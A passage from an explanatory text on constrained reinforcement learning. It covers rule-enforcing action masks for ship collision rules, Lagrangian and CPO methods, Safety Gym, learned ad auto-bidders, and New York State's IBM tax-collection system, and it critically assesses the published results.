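| Clear change of course | A turn of at least 20 degrees |
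| Acting in good time | The turn comes within 130 seconds, and the risk is over within 200 |
| Immediate danger | Within 180 seconds, the other ship could reach the learner's path by some possible movement |

The learner chooses from combinations of seven accelerations and seven turning rates. When no other ship is in the way, the mask allows all of them. If the learner's ship has to stand on, the mask allows only holding course and speed. If the ship has to give way, the program searches for manoeuvres that begin with a clear turn in the correct direction and end the risk of collision, and the mask allows only actions that start such a manoeuvre. In immediate danger, an emergency controller takes over.

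Krasowski and Althoff trained ten learners of each type and tested them on simulated near-collisions and on 49 close encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast.

| Rules during training | Mask in the test | Collisions, simulated | Reached goal, simulated | Reached goal, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3.1% | 86.8% | 83.1% |
| In the reward | No | 2.9% | 90.7% | 84.7% |
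| None | Yes | 0% | 44.0% | 78.3% |
| In the reward | Yes | 0% | 47.6% | 82.4% |
| In the reward and the mask | Yes | 0% | 86.3% | 78.2% |

The learners trained with a mask never broke the formal rules. In the simulated encounters, those with rules only in the reward broke them 2.2 times per run on average, counting every time step in which a stand-on ship failed to hold its course. But the learners with a mask reached the goal 4.4 percentage points less often, and their runs lasted 19 per cent longer.

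Adding the mask only after training roughly halved the success rate in the simulated encounters, probably because it forced the ships into situations they had rarely met in training. In recorded traffic, where encounters were less critical, the success rate fell by only 2 to 5 points. Training with the mask on is therefore the better choice when difficult encounters are expected.

The proof covers the rules as written in temporal logic, for two motorised ships on the open sea, and assumes exact knowledge of the other ship's position and speed. It does not cover collisions, because COLREGS do not define how to minimise risk in an emergency. No collisions occurred in tests. The parameters also have to be compatible with each other, because if the program detects an encounter too late, an emergency can begin in the middle of a correct give-way turn. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the parameters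 by hand and have no proof that a ship can always satisfy the rules.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses existing give-way rules for falsification, which means searching for situations in which a policy breaks a rule. Formal rules are thus useful for testing a policy even when no action mask enforces them.

### When no action passes

A mask can rule out every action if a car cuts in 20 metres ahead or the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, although in theory a correct mask always leaves at least one. When no action is left, the formula for the masked policy divides by zero, so the designer has to choose a fallback in advance.

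Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the actions with the lowest risk. A lane-changing program described in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) hands over to adaptive cruise control. A projection method that plans whole sequences of actions can continue with the last plan that worked. This is the strongest option because that plan already led to a safe region, but it fails if the unexpected event has made the plan unsafe.

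The law sometimes allows for such cases. The German rule, for example, gives a driver time to restore the gap after another car cuts in. Many designers likewise aim for *legal safety*, under which an unavoidable accident caused by someone else is not a violation.

### When rules conflict

Sometimes every action is illegal because the rules conflict. A ship may have to hold its course while one vessel overtakes it, but also turn away from another crossing its path. COLREGS put avoiding collisions first but do not specify which duty takes priority here, so Krasowski and Althoff left out encounters with more than two ships. The gap has become more pressing since 2026, when a new international safety code for autonomous ships made COLREGS compulsory for them.

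A common way to handle conflicting rules is a *rulebook*, which ranks the rules and permits breaking a lower one only to satisfy a higher one. For example, a car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone. Huang and colleagues rank the safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the limit on passing slower traffic last.

The law does not rank every rule against every other. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, therefore rank avoiding collisions above the duties to give way and to stand on, but do not rank those two duties against each other. Their method plans routes without reinforcement learning. Each ship has a fixed list of possible routes, and the program looks for combinations in which no ship could do better by changing only its own route. It then checks whether each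 rule violation was forced, meaning that the ship could not reduce it without doing worse on a rule that ranks higher or is not ranked against the broken one.

Seven simulated encounters of two to four ships produced no collisions, and every rule violation was forced. When three ships met in a triangle, each had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned, which broke the duty to stand on. One four-ship encounter had five forced violations. These findings depend on the lists of routes, since a longer list might contain a route that breaks fewer rules.

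Regulators can later rank some duties above others, and Lercher and colleagues proved that adding such rankings can only remove outcomes from the legal set. In a triangular encounter with one fishing boat, ranking duties towards the fishing boat above those towards ordinary motor vessels reduced the number of legal outcomes from 92 to 50. In all 42 removed outcomes, a motor vessel had failed to give way to the fishing boat.

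## Limiting average cost, with advertising budgets as the example

Limits on money, energy or wear often apply only to a total or an average, so the learner may choose where to use its allowance. An advertiser who overpays for one click can make up for it by paying less for the next, whereas a ship that fails to give way has broken the rule however well it behaves afterwards. Requiring the learner to be able to return to an earlier state makes little sense for such limits, because money spent on an advertisement can't be recovered. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept return-based safety as a rule of thumb for some robots but object that it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

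### A price on cost

Suppose a learner chooses once between two actions. One earns 10 and costs 1, the other earns 4 and costs nothing, and the average cost must not exceed 0.25. If the learner takes the costly action with probability p, its average reward is 4 + 6p and its average cost is p. The best policy therefore sets p to 0.25 and earns 5.5 on average.

With a neural network and thousands of steps, nobody can read the answer off like this. The usual method turns the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* takes the expected reward J_R of a policy π and subtracts a *multiplier* λ times the amount by which its expected cost J_C exceeds the limit d:

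L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The program searches for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimizes this maximum. In the example, L is 10 − 0.75λ for the costly action and 4 + 0.25λ for the free one. The larger of these two values is smallest at λ = 6, where both equal 5.5. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best average reward rises with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 would raise that reward by 0.06.

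The learner does best to take the costly action every time if the penalty is below 6, and never to take it if the penalty is above 6. At exactly 6 both actions are equally good, so no fixed penalty can single out the policy that takes the costly action a quarter of the time. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a penalty of 5 it avoided them but never learned to earn any reward.

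### One run in four

The best policy in the example meets the limit exactly, but incurs the cost in one run out of four. That is acceptable if low costs in some runs make up for high costs in others, as they usually do with money. If a company makes this choice 10,000 times, with a dollar at stake each time, it will pay about $2,500, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than $90. Staff hours can be pooled in the same way, which is why a tax agency can ration them.

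Runs without injuries don't make up for a run in which a worker is hurt, yet a designer who sets a limit of 0.25 injuries per run has approved an average of one injury in every four runs. Lowering the limit to 0.001 makes injuries rarer, but the learner will still use up the allowance whenever that earns more reward. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is, since a cost of 1 in every fourth run and a cost of 250 in every thousandth both average 0.25.

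Ray and colleagues mention a stricter option, which is to limit the average cost of the worst runs. If the worst quarter of runs may cost at most 0.25 on average, the learner in the example may take the costly action in only one of every 16 runs, and its average reward falls to 4.375.

### Adjusting the price during training

Since the right price is unknown at the start, the program adjusts it as training goes on. It runs the current policy, measures the average cost, improves the policy for reward minus λ times cost, and then updates the multiplier:

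λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

Here α is a step size. The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

In the example, suppose α = 1, the multiplier λ starts at 0, and the learner switches immediately to whichever action is better at the current λ, choosing the free one in a tie. It takes the costly action for the first eight updates, at four times the cost limit, while λ rises by 0.75 per update to reach 6. λ then cycles, with one costly round raising it from 5.75 to 6.5 and three free rounds bringing it back. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.25, but no single policy in the cycle is right, because each either always incurs the cost or never does.

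A neural-network policy changes more gradually, but its cost can still swing. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method of Achiam and colleagues kept the cost roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier doesn't solve this, since it may have fallen by the time the robot discovers a new, high-cost way of moving. In simpler tasks, a starting multiplier of 1,000 kept costs within the limit, but sometimes greatly reduced the reward.

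### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to respect the limit, including the ones in the middle of training. Their constrained policy optimization (CPO) computes a new multiplier from scratch at each update:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates its expected cost, along with how much each action raises or lowers future reward and future cost.
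2. Among policies close to the current one, it looks for the one with the largest estimated gain in reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. "Close" means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, is at most δ.
3. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost.
4. It shortens the step until the estimates from the sampled runs satisfy the limit.

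In the one-step example, a learner that began with the free action would raise the probability of the costly one a little at a time and stop at 0.25, without ever exceeding the limit. Longer tasks are harder because a new policy also visits different states, while CPO estimates the new cost from the states that the old policy visited. The bound on the excess, mentioned earlier, applies after an update that solves step 2 exactly:

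J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest change in expected cost, from any starting state, when the new policy chooses the first action and the old policy chooses all the later ones.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the discounted total cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each step costs at most 1, that total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 would require a δ almost 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning very slow. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the version of their update with a full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical. CPO approximates that version, and it also works from sampled data, which adds errors that the bound does not cover.

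In four of their five simulated tasks, they therefore built in a margin by adding a predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. In all five, CPO brought the cost it was limiting close to the ceiling and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) later addressed cases where no nearby policy meets the limit. Its algorithm optimises the reward and uses a projection to bring the policy back towards the limit, so every update has a solution.

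### Safety Gym and what followed

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested these methods more widely with Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks they built at OpenAI. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Safety Gym has three robots and 18 tasks with hazards, and the layout changes at the start of every run. Each step with an unsafe contact or inside a danger zone adds 1 to the cost.

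Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's average reward, its average cost per run, and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. The cost rate includes every cost incurred during learning, but they point out that a learner whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as one whose cost is steady.

The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. All figures are relative to PPO without a limit. Excess cost is the amount above the limit.

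| Method | Final reward | Final excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO, which extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), kept more than three quarters of the reward, but its excess cost was more than half that of a learner with no limit. The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below any that meets it, so CPO ranked below the simpler Lagrangian approach it had beaten in 2017, a result they called surprising.

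*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes how this led back to the Lagrangian. The ordinary multiplier update adds up past errors, which control engineers call integral control, and it tends to overshoot. Adding one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the excess is changing turns the update into a *PID controller* (proportional, integral, derivative), the kind used in many thermostats and factory valves. On Safety Gym tasks, the extra terms damped the swings in cost and made training much less sensitive to its settings.

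Results from 2026 are still uneven. In the experiments described earlier, CPO did well at balancing a pole on a cart but far exceeded its limit on falls with a four-legged robot.

### Budgets and target costs

Average limits have had their largest business tests in online advertising. When someone opens a page with advertising space, the platform auctions the space. A large platform runs thousands of auctions a second, so it offers advertisers an *auto-bidder*, a program that bids for them. The advertiser sets a budget and often a target, such as paying at most $5 per sale on average.

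The two limits behave differently. A program can enforce a budget at every moment by ceasing to bid when the money runs out. Whether a campaign met its target cost is certain only at the end. The target can still be written as a limit on a total, since paying at most $5 per sale is the same as requiring

Σ (spending − 5 × sales) ≤ 0

A multiplier then determines how much the auto-bidder bids. Suppose the budget is the only limit. With multiplier λ, an advertising slot worth v that sells at price c contributes v − λc to the Lagrangian, so it is worth buying whenever the price is below v/λ. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bid of v/λ wins exactly those slots. At λ = 2, the auto-bidder bids $5 for a slot worth $10. When there is also a target cost, the best bid includes a term for each limit (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *PRO-Bid*). The right multipliers depend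 on competitors and traffic, which change from hour to hour, so the auto-bidder has to keep adjusting.

Researchers compare auto-bidders on AuctionNet, a public simulation of such a market. PRO-Bid, developed with Alibaba, had the best overall score in its authors' comparison of nine methods. The table shows four of those methods at the standard budget.

| Method | Value won | Cost per sale relative to target | Episodes over target | Score |
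|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Bid | 390 | 0.86 | 23% | 372 |
| GAVE | 400 | 1.04 | 48% | 363 |
| GAS | 379 | 0.97 | 38% | 351 |
| IQL | 329 | 0.87 | 29% | 314 |

PRO-Bid's average cost was 14 per cent below the target, yet nearly a quarter of its episodes exceeded it. Almost all the published rates are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 test episodes. If so, PRO-Bid met the target in only three more episodes than IQL. The score also penalises misses lightly. When the actual cost exceeds the target, the value won is multiplied by the square of the ratio of target to actual cost, so exceeding the target by 10 per cent lowers the score by only 17 per cent. GAVE came second although it missed the target almost half the time.

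*HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 338 on the same benchmark for a system built at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. This score is not comparable with PRO-Bid's because it is the average of only the best 5 of 30 trials in each configuration.

### Four tests on live traffic

The learned auto-bidders that companies have tested with real money differ in how much the learner controls. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), Meta used learning to tune a couple of dozen numbers in an existing bidding formula, and the tuned formula then stayed fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026), a learner picks one of nine controller settings for each campaign once a day. HOBA switches between ready-made bidding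 programs every two minutes, and PRO-Bid sets the bidding multiplier directly.

| System | Limits | Test against the existing system | Compliance | Value and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Budget, campaign length | Two one-week tests, about 50 billion ad displays each | No figure | Value up 0.17% and 0.16%; revenue up, amount undisclosed |
| Pinterest | Budget and schedule; low cost per click as a goal | One week | No figure | Revenue flat; cost per click down 0.25% |
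| HOBA | Budget, target cost | One week, 4,982 campaigns | Up from 90.0% to 93.2%, weighted by spending | Value of sales and other conversions up 8.1% |
| PRO-Bid | Budget, optional target for cost per click or return | One week, 10% of traffic | Up 6.18%, levels undisclosed | Value of sales up 7.07% |

All four teams evaluated systems they had built themselves, at companies that employ some or all of the authors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an outsider's account of the Meta system but relies on Meta's figures.

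### Small gains at Meta and Pinterest

Korenkevych and colleagues say that at some companies' scale, a slightly worse bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours, so they never let a half-trained learner bid. They first ran the existing formula with random changes to its bids, typically about 5 and never more than 50 per cent. This lowered performance by about 0.5 per cent for two weeks on a small share of traffic, which was close to the most they would accept. The experiment produced records of about 200,000 week-long campaigns.

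The learner trained on these records alone, using an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of bids unlike those in the data. The team used a simulator to help choose the size of this penalty. Learning became unstable when the penalty was too small, and the formula hardly changed when it was too large. After training, the team discarded the neural networks and deployed only the retuned formula, which engineers and advertisers could still understand.

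In the first live test, the gain in value was between 0.05 and 0.30 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In the second, run after the launch with the old formula as the challenger, it was between 0.03 and 0.27 per cent. The effect is small but probably real. Rawat says it is small because the existing formula was already good. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also limited, because the learner can only reach versions of the same formula and its data are reliable only near the original settings. This system needs no multiplier for the budget, because a campaign ends when its money is gone.

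Pinterest's existing auto-bidder is a PID controller that adjusts bids every few seconds. The learner can raise, lower or keep each of two of the controller's settings, for example by 20 per cent, which gives the nine combinations. It scores each combination as the predicted gain in budget use minus a weight times the predicted change in cost per click. This weight serves as λ, but Zhou and colleagues set it by a fixed schedule, so the method penalises a higher cost per click without capping it. The weight is high early in a campaign, when unspent money can roll over to the next day, and falls towards the end, when using up the budget matters more.

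The system sets aside part of each campaign's budget to try random settings, so it can keep learning after launch. A bad experiment can waste no more than that part.

The 0.25 per cent fall in cost per click was statistically significant. In campaigns that finished during the test, revenue rose by 0.43 per cent and cost per click by 0.18 per cent, as the schedule was designed to produce. It is unclear why cost per click fell by more in both low-budget campaigns (0.66 per cent) and high-budget campaigns (0.90 per cent) than it did overall. Clicks may have shifted towards more expensive campaigns, or the two groups may leave some campaigns out. Over the two months after launch, cost per click was between 0.7 and 1.0 per cent lower than in a small comparison group, but the groups were too unequal in size for Zhou and colleagues to run a statistical test.

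### Larger gains at Kuaishou and Alibaba

In HOBA, a large language model reviews each campaign once an hour and sets a lower and upper bound on bids. A learner then picks among five to ten bidding programs that engineers have trained in advance. Because it can only choose among these programs, the learner can't produce a ruinous bid of its own. Another rule keeps each bid within about 20 per cent of the previous one.

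These bounds don't guarantee that a campaign meets its target cost, although Wu and colleagues at Kuaishou claim that they guarantee compliance with both the budget and the target. The upper bound can be as high as three times the target, and limiting each bid doesn't determine the average cost of a sale. In the test, campaigns that accounted for 6.8 per cent of spending still missed their target, an improvement from 10 per cent. HOBA is the only one of the four systems with published compliance rates before and after.

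Some of the money figures are inconsistent. Dividing the value of conversions by the reported return on spending gives spending of about $9.0 million under HOBA, which is more than the campaigns' total budget of $8.7 million, yet HOBA reportedly used only 97.8 per cent of that budget. The same calculation gives $8.6 million for the old system. By these estimates, more than half of the 8.1 per cent gain in value came from spending more of the advertisers' money, and the rest from spending it better.

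PRO-Bid keeps running totals of the money it may still spend and the value it still has to win. With a budget of $100 and a target of $5 per sale, it needs 20 sales. If it has spent $60 on 8 sales, it has $40 left for the other 12 and can afford only $3.33 for each, so it bids more cautiously. On AuctionNet, removing the running total for cost raised the share of episodes over target from 23 to 29 per cent.

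The existing system in the live test was also a reinforcement learner, so the 7 per cent gain is more impressive than the same gain over a crude rule would be. But Wu and colleagues at Alibaba give only relative changes, for commercial confidentiality, so a 6.18 per cent rise in compliance could mean going from 50 to 53 per cent or from 90 to 96. Return on advertising spending rose by 7.98 per cent, slightly more than the value of sales, which implies that advertisers spent almost 1 per cent less. Unlike at Kuaishou, the gain did not come from higher spending.

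### When every advertiser uses the same bidder

A test on part of the traffic can overstate how well a bidding system will do once every advertiser uses it, because the bidders then compete with each other. Rawat describes an Alibaba system from 2018 that set bids hour by hour within a daily budget. With ten advertisers who bid on different keywords, it raised purchases per unit of cost by 35 per cent. With a thousand advertisers competing for the same space, the gain fell to 6 per cent. Adding the total purchases of all advertisers to each learner's reward raised the gain to 13 per cent.

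HOBA's reported gain in return on spending did not shrink in this way. It rose from 3.0 per cent when 5 per cent of advertisements used HOBA to 3.3 per cent at 20 per cent and 3.5 per cent after the full launch. But the full launch left no simultaneous comparison group, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the last figure.

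## Case: tax collection in New York State

A tax agency must obey laws that forbid some actions outright and stay within a total number of staff hours, which managers can spread over many cases. In December 2009 the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance began using a system, developed with IBM, that learned under both kinds of limit. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the method, and *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports the first year's results. Both papers come mainly from IBM and department staff, so they are accounts by the people who built the system.

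The department collects over $1 billion a year in overdue taxes and has more than a million debtors. For each one, it has to decide whether to act, what to do, which office should do it, and when. Before 2009, the call centre took the same steps in every case: a phone call, then a warrant, then a levy. A *warrant* here is a claim that the state files against the debtor, with the force of a court judgment. A *levy* orders a third party, such as a bank, to hand over the debtor's money. By law, the state must file a warrant before it can levy an account, take part of the debtor's wages or seize other property.

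This path was the same for first-time and chronic late payers. Some cases also stayed in the call centre so long that the business had closed by the time a field agent took over.

A warrant brings in money only through the later actions it makes possible, so a program that chose actions by their immediate return would never issue one. The team therefore modelled collection as an MDP. General Electric had done the same for overdue consumer credit by 1992, but with a small, fixed set of states.

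### Features, actions and rules

In the New York system, a taxpayer's state consists of about 200 features, including total debt, recent payments, bankruptcies, open warrants and the number of bank accounts or other sources of money open to a levy. The reward is the money collected, and it can also include other measures of compliance.

The program chooses among eleven actions. Each has an average cost in staff time, estimated from past records, and a daily maximum. These are the main ones:

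| Action | Staff time | Daily maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 36 seconds | 5,000 |
| Phone call | 8.4 minutes | 2,000 |
| Warrant | 36 seconds | 5,000 |
| Deduction from wages | 36 seconds | 10 |
| Levy | 5.4 minutes | 5,000 |
| Field visit | 37.5 minutes | 5,000 |
| Move to a district office | None at first | 5,910 |

The program can also move a case to one of three specialist groups or do nothing. In the example settings, the call centre has 225 staff hours a day, enough for about 1,600 phone calls if staff do nothing else. Moving a case takes no time at first, but the office that receives it will have to work on it, and the program includes that later work in its planning.

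The department's staff wrote a catalogue of about 300 legal and business rules. A separate program applies them to each case and marks every action as allowed or forbidden, which works like an action mask. Abe and colleagues give four examples:

| Rule | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| 2601 | A levy on a taxpayer who has no completed warrant |
| 2000.1 | Contact with a taxpayer who has no tax bill ready for collection |
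| 2005.9 | A letter to a taxpayer with an active 30-day promise to pay |
| 502.12 | A collection letter to an invalid address |

Only the first of these clearly enforces the legal order of steps. The others mostly prevent wasted effort and needless contact.

### Replacing the maximum

Q-learning, which values an action partly by the best action that could follow it, uses this update:

V(s, a) ← E[ R(s, a) + γ max V(s′, a′) ]

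The maximum, taken over the next actions a′, assumes that the department can always take the best next action. With too few staff, it can't. Abe and colleagues therefore use a constrained version of this update:

V(s, a) ← E[ R(s, a) + γ V(s′, π*(s′)) ]

Here π* is the policy with the highest average value over all taxpayers, out of the policies that obey the rules and fit the available staff hours.

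Suppose 1,000 debtors have warrants, a levy on each would bring in $500, and staff have time for 400 levies. Ignoring discounting, the ordinary update assigns a warrant a value of $500, while the constrained update assigns it $200 because staff can levy only 40 per cent of the debtors. If a phone call to a debtor without a warrant brings in $300, the ordinary learner issues a warrant and the constrained learner makes the call.

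Unlike a standard constrained MDP, the New York version limits the work planned for all taxpayers at any one time, because the department can't use next month's staff hours on today's cases. To calculate this limit during training, Abe and colleagues assume that the mix of taxpayers stays fairly stable, arguing that current collection actions do little to change it.

### Alternating between estimates and allocations

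Training repeats two calculations. The first is a *segmented regression*, which divides taxpayers into groups that respond similarly and estimates how much each action adds to long-term revenue in each group. The second is a linear program that decides how many taxpayers in each group should receive each action. Write R(x, a) for the estimated gain from action a in segment x, C(x, a) for its staff time, M(x, a) for the number of taxpayers who receive it, n(x) for the size of the segment and B for the hours available. The program solves

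maximise Σ R(x, a) M(x, a)  subject to  Σ C(x, a) M(x, a) ≤ B  and  Σₐ M(x, a) = n(x)

The last condition assigns each taxpayer exactly one action, which may be to do nothing. In practice, each office has its own limit on hours, and the program subdivides the segments by office and by which actions the rules allow.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Collect snapshots of past cases, with the action that staff took and the money that followed.
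2. Apply the rule catalogue to mark the allowed actions in each snapshot.
3. Run the regression to form segments and estimate the effect of each action.
4. Run the linear program to find the best allocation.
5. Use that allocation as π* to update the value of every past action, then return to step 3.

The segments change from round to round because each round accounts for results further in the future. The first round can group taxpayers only by immediate payments, while later rounds can group them by how much money a warrant eventually brings in.

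Cases come up for review at irregular intervals, so the deployed version works with the *advantage* of an action, which is its value relative to the best action, divided by the time to the next review:

A(s, a) = ( Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′) ) / Δt

Q is the long-term value written as V above. If waiting brings in $60 less than calling, and the next review is 30 days away, waiting has an advantage of −$2 a day. As in the value update, the constrained version chooses the best feasible policy instead of taking the maximum.

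The team trained the system on about a million snapshots from a few hundred thousand taxpayers, without experimenting on anyone. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) classifies the system as constrained offline reinforcement learning. Like Meta's bidding records, the data are a poor guide to the effects of actions that staff had rarely tried.

Abe and colleagues compared the constrained update with ordinary reinforcement learning that applied the limits only at the end, when allocating actions. They used records of charity mailings and of a department store's marketing, and made up the resource limits. The constrained version did better on both datasets after several rounds. On the charity data, the final difference was about 4 per cent of the revenue under the original mailing policy.

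### Segment 212

The output of training is a list of segments, each with an allocation. Segment 212 contains taxpayers who meet these conditions, among others:

- The case is in the call centre and has no warrant.
- The taxpayer paid less than a certain amount of tax last year.
- At least one bank account or other source of money is open to a levy.
- The taxpayer is marked as inactive for sales tax.
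- No payment has arrived since the last collection action.

The program allocates warrants to 5,103 of the 5,255 taxpayers in the segment and no action to the other 152. It can't levy any of them yet because of rule 2601. The third condition matters only for a later levy, so Abe and colleagues take its presence as a sign that the program is taking later actions into account, as intended.

The effect of limited staff is easier to see in segment 341, where taxpayers have sizeable debts, paid tax last year and appear able to pay. The program sends 201 of them to district offices and takes no action on the other 1,424. In segment 437, where taxpayers paid a lot of tax last year, most get a letter.

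Every week the system reviews taxpayers whose records have changed or whose next review is due. Another program reconciles recommendations for related taxpayers so that, for example, two offices don't pursue them separately. Miller and colleagues report that the system produces over 30,000 automated actions and over 8,000 tasks for people each week. A project team of 5 to 15 people checks the rules and allocations and oversees the staffing limits.

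### Results of the first year

| Measure | Change from 2009 to 2010 |
|---|---|
| Total collected | Up $83 million (8%) |
| Number of warrants | Down 9% |
| Revenue per warrant | Up 22% |
| Number of levies | Down 3% |
| Revenue per levy | Up 11% |
| Revenue from field offices | Up $32 million (12%) |
| Average age of cases assigned to the field | Down 9.3% |

Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011), in a short summary with the same title as their earlier paper, add that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these enforcement actions.

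Revenue normally grew by 2 to 4 per cent a year, so Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 to $50 million in its first year and expect $120 to $150 million over three. The original three-year target was $90 million according to the 2011 summary and the abstract of the 2012 paper, but $99 million according to that paper's main text. Earlier forecasts, in the 2010 paper and from a state official quoted in Route Fifty's *Tax evaders beware* (2010), were about $100 million. The first-year estimate is ahead of schedule by any of these figures.

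The rise in revenue per warrant is too large to come only from dropping unproductive warrants. Cutting 9 per cent of warrants would have raised the average by only 10 per cent, even if those warrants had brought in nothing. The average rose by 22 per cent, so total revenue from warrants grew by about 11 per cent. The same calculation gives about 8 per cent for levies. Warrants bring in over $250 million a year and levies over $150 million, so together they account for perhaps $35 to $40 million of the increase.

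### How much of it was the system?

This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so the estimate of the system's effect depends on what we assume revenue would have been without it. Miller and colleagues' own figures support several such assumptions.

| Assumed growth without the system | Basis | Revenue left to credit to the system |
|---|---|---|
| About 0% | Department's forecast for 2010 | $83 million |
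| 2% | Low end of normal growth | $63 million |
| 4% | High end of normal growth | $43 million |
| 6% | Growth in 2009 | $22 million |

The paper gives three reasons to expect weak collections in 2010. In 2009 the state had begun requiring banks to compare their account holders with its file of judgment debtors, which produced a one-time surge in accounts to levy. The call centre was short of staff until October 2010, and the economy was only beginning to recover from a recession. The third reason is weaker than the others, because collections after the 2001 recession held up in the first year of recovery and fell only in the second.

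The bank matching could also have improved the 2010 figures, because it made warrants more useful by making it easier to trace a debtor with a warrant to a bank account. If some of the earlier actions in the comparison were taken before the matching began, part of the gain per warrant and per levy is due to the banks' search.

A bigger difficulty is a discount programme that Miller and colleagues do not mention. From 15 January to 15 March 2010, the state reduced penalties and interest for people who paid off old tax debts in full. *Senator LaValle Reports Tax Amnesty Program*, a notice from the New York State Senate, puts the reduction at up to 80 per cent on bills issued by the end of 2003 and 50 per cent on those from the following three years. The state's budget office expected the programme to bring in $250 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Flanagan Making Residents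 Aware Of State Tax Program* (2010). By mid-March the expected total had fallen to about $50 million, according to an Associated Press story carried by WNBZ News, *Tax amnesty efforts not working* (2010).

If the department's 2010 collections include that $50 million, it and normal growth of 2 to 4 per cent would total $70 to $90 million, which is the whole increase. It isn't clear whether the collections include it, and some of the people who took the discount would have paid anyway. The Sales Tax Institute reported that in March 2010 the state also began publishing monthly lists of its 250 largest business debtors and 250 largest individual debtors, which may have prompted further payments.

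The results from the field offices are harder to explain in this way. Cases reached them sooner as a direct result of how the system assigned work, and eWeek's *IBM Analytics Helps New York State Recover $83 Million in Taxes* repeats IBM's figure of 15 per cent more money per staff day. The system probably raised revenue, but the published data don't show how much of the increase came from it rather than from the discount and the bank matching. Even a fairly small share of the increase would have repaid the department's investment of about $4 million.

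Before the results came in, Abe and colleagues had estimated the benefit from old records. They multiplied the money that followed each past action by the new policy's probability of taking that action, divided by the old policy's. If staff issued warrants in 20 per cent of similar cases and the new policy would in 60 per cent, each past warrant counts three times. The estimate clearly favoured the new policy, but it is reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the staff's choices and the taxpayers' payments. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026) describes how such an influence distorts estimates when banks forgive part of a debt. Customers in worse financial health usually get larger reductions, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of the reduction with that of their finances.

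Randomly assigning cases to the old or new procedure would have settled much of this. That paper describes such trials as impractical for debt write-downs, for ethical and regulatory reasons. But the New York software could already run two models side by side until one led by a statistically significant margin. Neither Abe and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues report a result from this feature.

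### What the rule catalogue could protect

The catalogue prevented levies without a warrant, whatever the learner predicted, as long as the department's record of warrants was correct. It could also enforce any other condition that staff had written down and that could be checked against the data.

However, an allowed action only had to increase revenue and stay within the limits. The basic reward had no separate penalty for harming debtors, so the fall in warrants was a by-product of collecting more money. If the records had shown that more warrants would bring in more money, the system would have issued more, up to the daily maximum.

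In January 2010, weeks after the launch, the New York State Bar Association's *Report On Proposed Changes To New York State Statute Of Limitations* (2010) called the state's collection rules unduly harsh on taxpayers. Once the state had filed a warrant, it could collect for twenty years, and any payment, even an involuntary one, restarted that period. The state could therefore extend its time to collect by levying a debtor's money. New York also offered fewer ways to settle a debt than the federal government, which gives debtors a chance to ask for "currently not collectible" status before it seizes their money.

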